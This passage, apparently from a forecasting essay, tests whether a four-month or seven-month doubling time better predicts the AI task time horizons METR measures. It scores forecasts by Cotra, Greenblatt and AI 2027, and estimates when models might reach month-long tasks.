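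Part of the slow line's error comes from its starting point. In February 2025 the line was at 42 minutes, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's measured horizon was 56 minutes. If both rates start from 56 minutes, the slow rate's typical error falls to a factor of 1.4 and the fast rate's stays at 1.2. The fast rate therefore predicted 2025 better, but much of its lead comes from Opus 4.5, without which the errors are 1.3 and 1.2. The doubling time that best fits all six models from the 56-minute start is 135 days, or about four and a half months, slightly longer than the fast rate's four months.

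If extended to February 2026, the slow line reaches 2.2 hours and the fast line reaches 7.1 hours. METR tested Opus 4.6 only on the new tasks, where GPT-5 had scored 55% higher than on the old ones. Raising both predictions by 55% to adjust for the change in tasks gives 3.4 and 11 hours. METR measured 12 hours for Opus 4.6.

### Why 2026 is hard to score

Opus 4.6 is the last record-holder whose time horizon the TH1.1 tasks could measure even roughly. Even at the seven-month rate, the record would have passed METR's 16-hour limit for reliable measurements within three months. By early May 2026, both rates predicted time horizons too long for the test to measure, so a higher score could no longer show which rate was more accurate.

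The longer TH2 tasks made scoring possible again. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues extrapolated their trend to a time horizon of 200 hours in July 2027. Working backwards at their doubling time of 3.6 months puts the trend at 40 to 50 hours when they published, which fits the report that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks about a working week long. Predictions for that month depend heavily on the starting model:

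| Starting point | Seven-month prediction | Four-month prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (1 hour, February 2025) | 8 hours | 37 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (12 hours, February 2026) | 31 hours | 62 hours |

Extrapolating from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a four-month doubling time comes close to the actual time horizon after 21 months, while a seven-month doubling time gives a horizon that is too low by a factor of about five or six. The change of tasks is unlikely to explain an error that large. The largest systematic error in the human completion times that ErnestScribbler considered would change time horizons by a factor of 2.3.

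Measured from Opus 4.6, METR's trend is almost exactly halfway between the two predictions, with a doubling time of about five months. But Opus 4.6's score may well be too high. If its true time horizon was 8.4 hours, as Barry's correction for noisy task lengths suggested, the doubling time from February to November was 3.9 months. Growth within 2026 therefore can't show which rate is better, because the uncertainty about the time horizon at the start of the year is as large as the difference between the predictions.

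### Forecasts made in public

On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest 50% horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th percentile of about 40. She started from the long-run trend, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and raised the figure because the recent trend might be faster. The record was then Opus 4.5's 4 hours 49 minutes on the old tasks, so her median implied a doubling time of 5.7 months. A four-month doubling time would have given about 47 hours, above her 80th percentile.

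Less than two months later, Cotra wrote that the forecast already felt much too conservative. Opus 4.6 had reached a time horizon of about 12 hours in February. She didn't take that number literally, but the results behind it impressed her. Of 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. Agents had also built a C compiler and a web browser from very precise specifications, projects that would take a person weeks or months. She now guessed that the time horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of 2026, if anyone could measure it. Growth from 12 hours in February to 100 hours by the end of the year would require a doubling time of about 3.5 months.

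Cotra's January and March forecasts both run to 31 December, so they can only be scored provisionally. If METR's November trend continues until then, the time horizon will reach 50 to 65 hours. That is more than double her January median and above the 80th percentile of that forecast, but well short of her March guess. By this measure, she gave the recent trend too little weight in January, and her March guess was too high because she started from a very high and very uncertain measurement.

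Greenblatt had made a similar compromise between old and new rates. His 170-day doubling time, from the August 2025 post for Redwood Research, implies a two-week (80-hour) time horizon around the start of 2028. Starting from GPT-5, his rate gives 214 minutes for Opus 4.5 on the old tasks and 334 on the new ones. METR measured 289 and 320, so his forecast was at first somewhat low on the old tasks and close on the new ones. For November 2026, his rate gives 16 to 24 hours, about half of what METR's trend gives, or less. If METR's trend continues, the time horizon will reach 80 hours in early 2027, roughly ten months before his date.

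He also gave a 25% chance that models would complete month-long tasks 80% of the time by the start of 2028, and calculated that this would require an average doubling time of 96 days. It is too early to judge that forecast. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of a little over an hour, and reaching a month by the start of 2028 from there would require a doubling time of about 95 days. The 80% horizon grew more slowly than that between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6.

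*METR Time Horizons* makes the clearest public forecast of a return to the old rate, predicting seven-month doublings in 2027. Starting from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, the time horizon in late November 2026 would have been 17 hours with an immediate return to seven-month doublings, about 31 hours with a gradual slowdown over the year, and about 56 hours with continued 3.5-month doublings. METR's trend of 40 to 50 hours suggests that any slowdown has been slight. The prediction for 2027 could still come true, but growth would have to slow sharply.

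Forecasts of accelerating growth have done badly too. AI 2027 forecast an 80% horizon for the end of 2025 that was about three doublings above those GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Opus 4.5 achieved that November. The error is even larger if the scenario is read as a forecast about real work. Naam calculates that it overstates the 80% horizons OpenAI and Google measured on their own internal tasks by factors of 111 and 114.

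### When models could reach a working month

The choice of rate matters most for distant forecasts. The usual milestone is a working month, or 167 hours. The next table shows when time horizons would reach it at each rate from four starting points, taking METR's trend in November 2026 as 45 hours.

| Starting point | Seven months | Four months | 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | June 2029 | August 2027 | May 2027 |
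| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | October 2028 | July 2027 | May 2027 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | April 2028 | May 2027 | March 2027 |
| METR's trend (November 2026) | December 2027 | July 2027 | June 2027 |

If a doubling time is right, the date it predicts should stay about the same as new models arrive. The dates predicted by the four-month doubling time stay within a few months of each other. The date predicted by the seven-month doubling time moves a year and a half earlier over 21 months, because new models keep reaching longer horizons sooner than it predicts. The gap between the two predicted dates also shrinks, from 22 months to less than six, since fewer doublings remain.

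Kwa and colleagues extrapolated the long-run trend and projected that AI task horizons would reach one working month between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Using only the growth from 2024 and 2025 moved their date about two and a half years earlier, far more than any plausible error in the level of the horizon would. Even if the doubling time returned to seven months now, METR's latest trend would reach a one-month horizon before mid-2028.

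Errors in the level of time horizons also shift the forecast date less when growth is fast. If all time horizons are too long by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3, the milestone comes eight months later with a seven-month doubling time and five months later with a four-month doubling time. A tenfold error, which Kwa and colleagues used as an extreme case, delays it by 23 months with the seven-month doubling time and 13 months with the four-month one.

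METR's extrapolation to 200 hours in July 2027 implies a horizon of one working month in about June, but these dates are very uncertain. The interval for the doubling time runs from 2.1 to 4.9 months. Starting from 45 hours in November, that gives a horizon of about 135 to 590 hours by mid-July. Kinniment and colleagues also warn in the title of their post that the relevant capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Checking a trend past 200 hours would require tasks that take a person five weeks, and few such tasks have reliable human times.

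### How far a good short-term record reaches

The four-month rate has predicted the record well for nearly two years. That is decent evidence about the next few months, because the causes of progress rarely disappear suddenly, but much weaker evidence about 2029 or 2030. A lasting change of slope, a one-time jump still under way and mild acceleration all predict similar time horizons at first, so a correct forecast for 2025 supports all three. The six good predictions also count for much less than six independent trials, because the same developers made most of the models with similar methods and METR tested them largely on the same tasks.

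The seven-month doubling time fit the years from 2019 to early 2025 well, but it failed as a forecast within months. The four-month doubling time has a shorter record and could also fail, by proving either too long or too short.

Forecasters disagree about how likely the trend is to accelerate. Greenblatt gave a 10 to 15% chance that task horizons would accelerate enough to double twice as fast, on average, as his 170-day trend until models could do month-long tasks 80% of the time. He reported that AI 2027's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, put the chance at about 35%. Greenblatt expected acceleration to matter more later, once models had the general skills that let someone who can manage a project of a few months also manage one of several years.

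Given the uneven difficulty that Nguyen and Fithian found, going from 10 hours to 40 and going from 40 to 160 may require different amounts of progress, though each is two doublings. Cotra also argues that a one-hour debugging job is nearly impossible to divide among several people, but a month-long software project usually divides into parts, and a year-long one almost always does. If most long projects are collections of shorter tasks, a team of agents that can each reliably do 80 hours of work might manage projects of any length. Cotra doubts that this would work completely, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. To the extent that it does work, AI agents could complete useful projects of a month or more well before any single model has a 167-hour time horizon, whichever doubling time is right.
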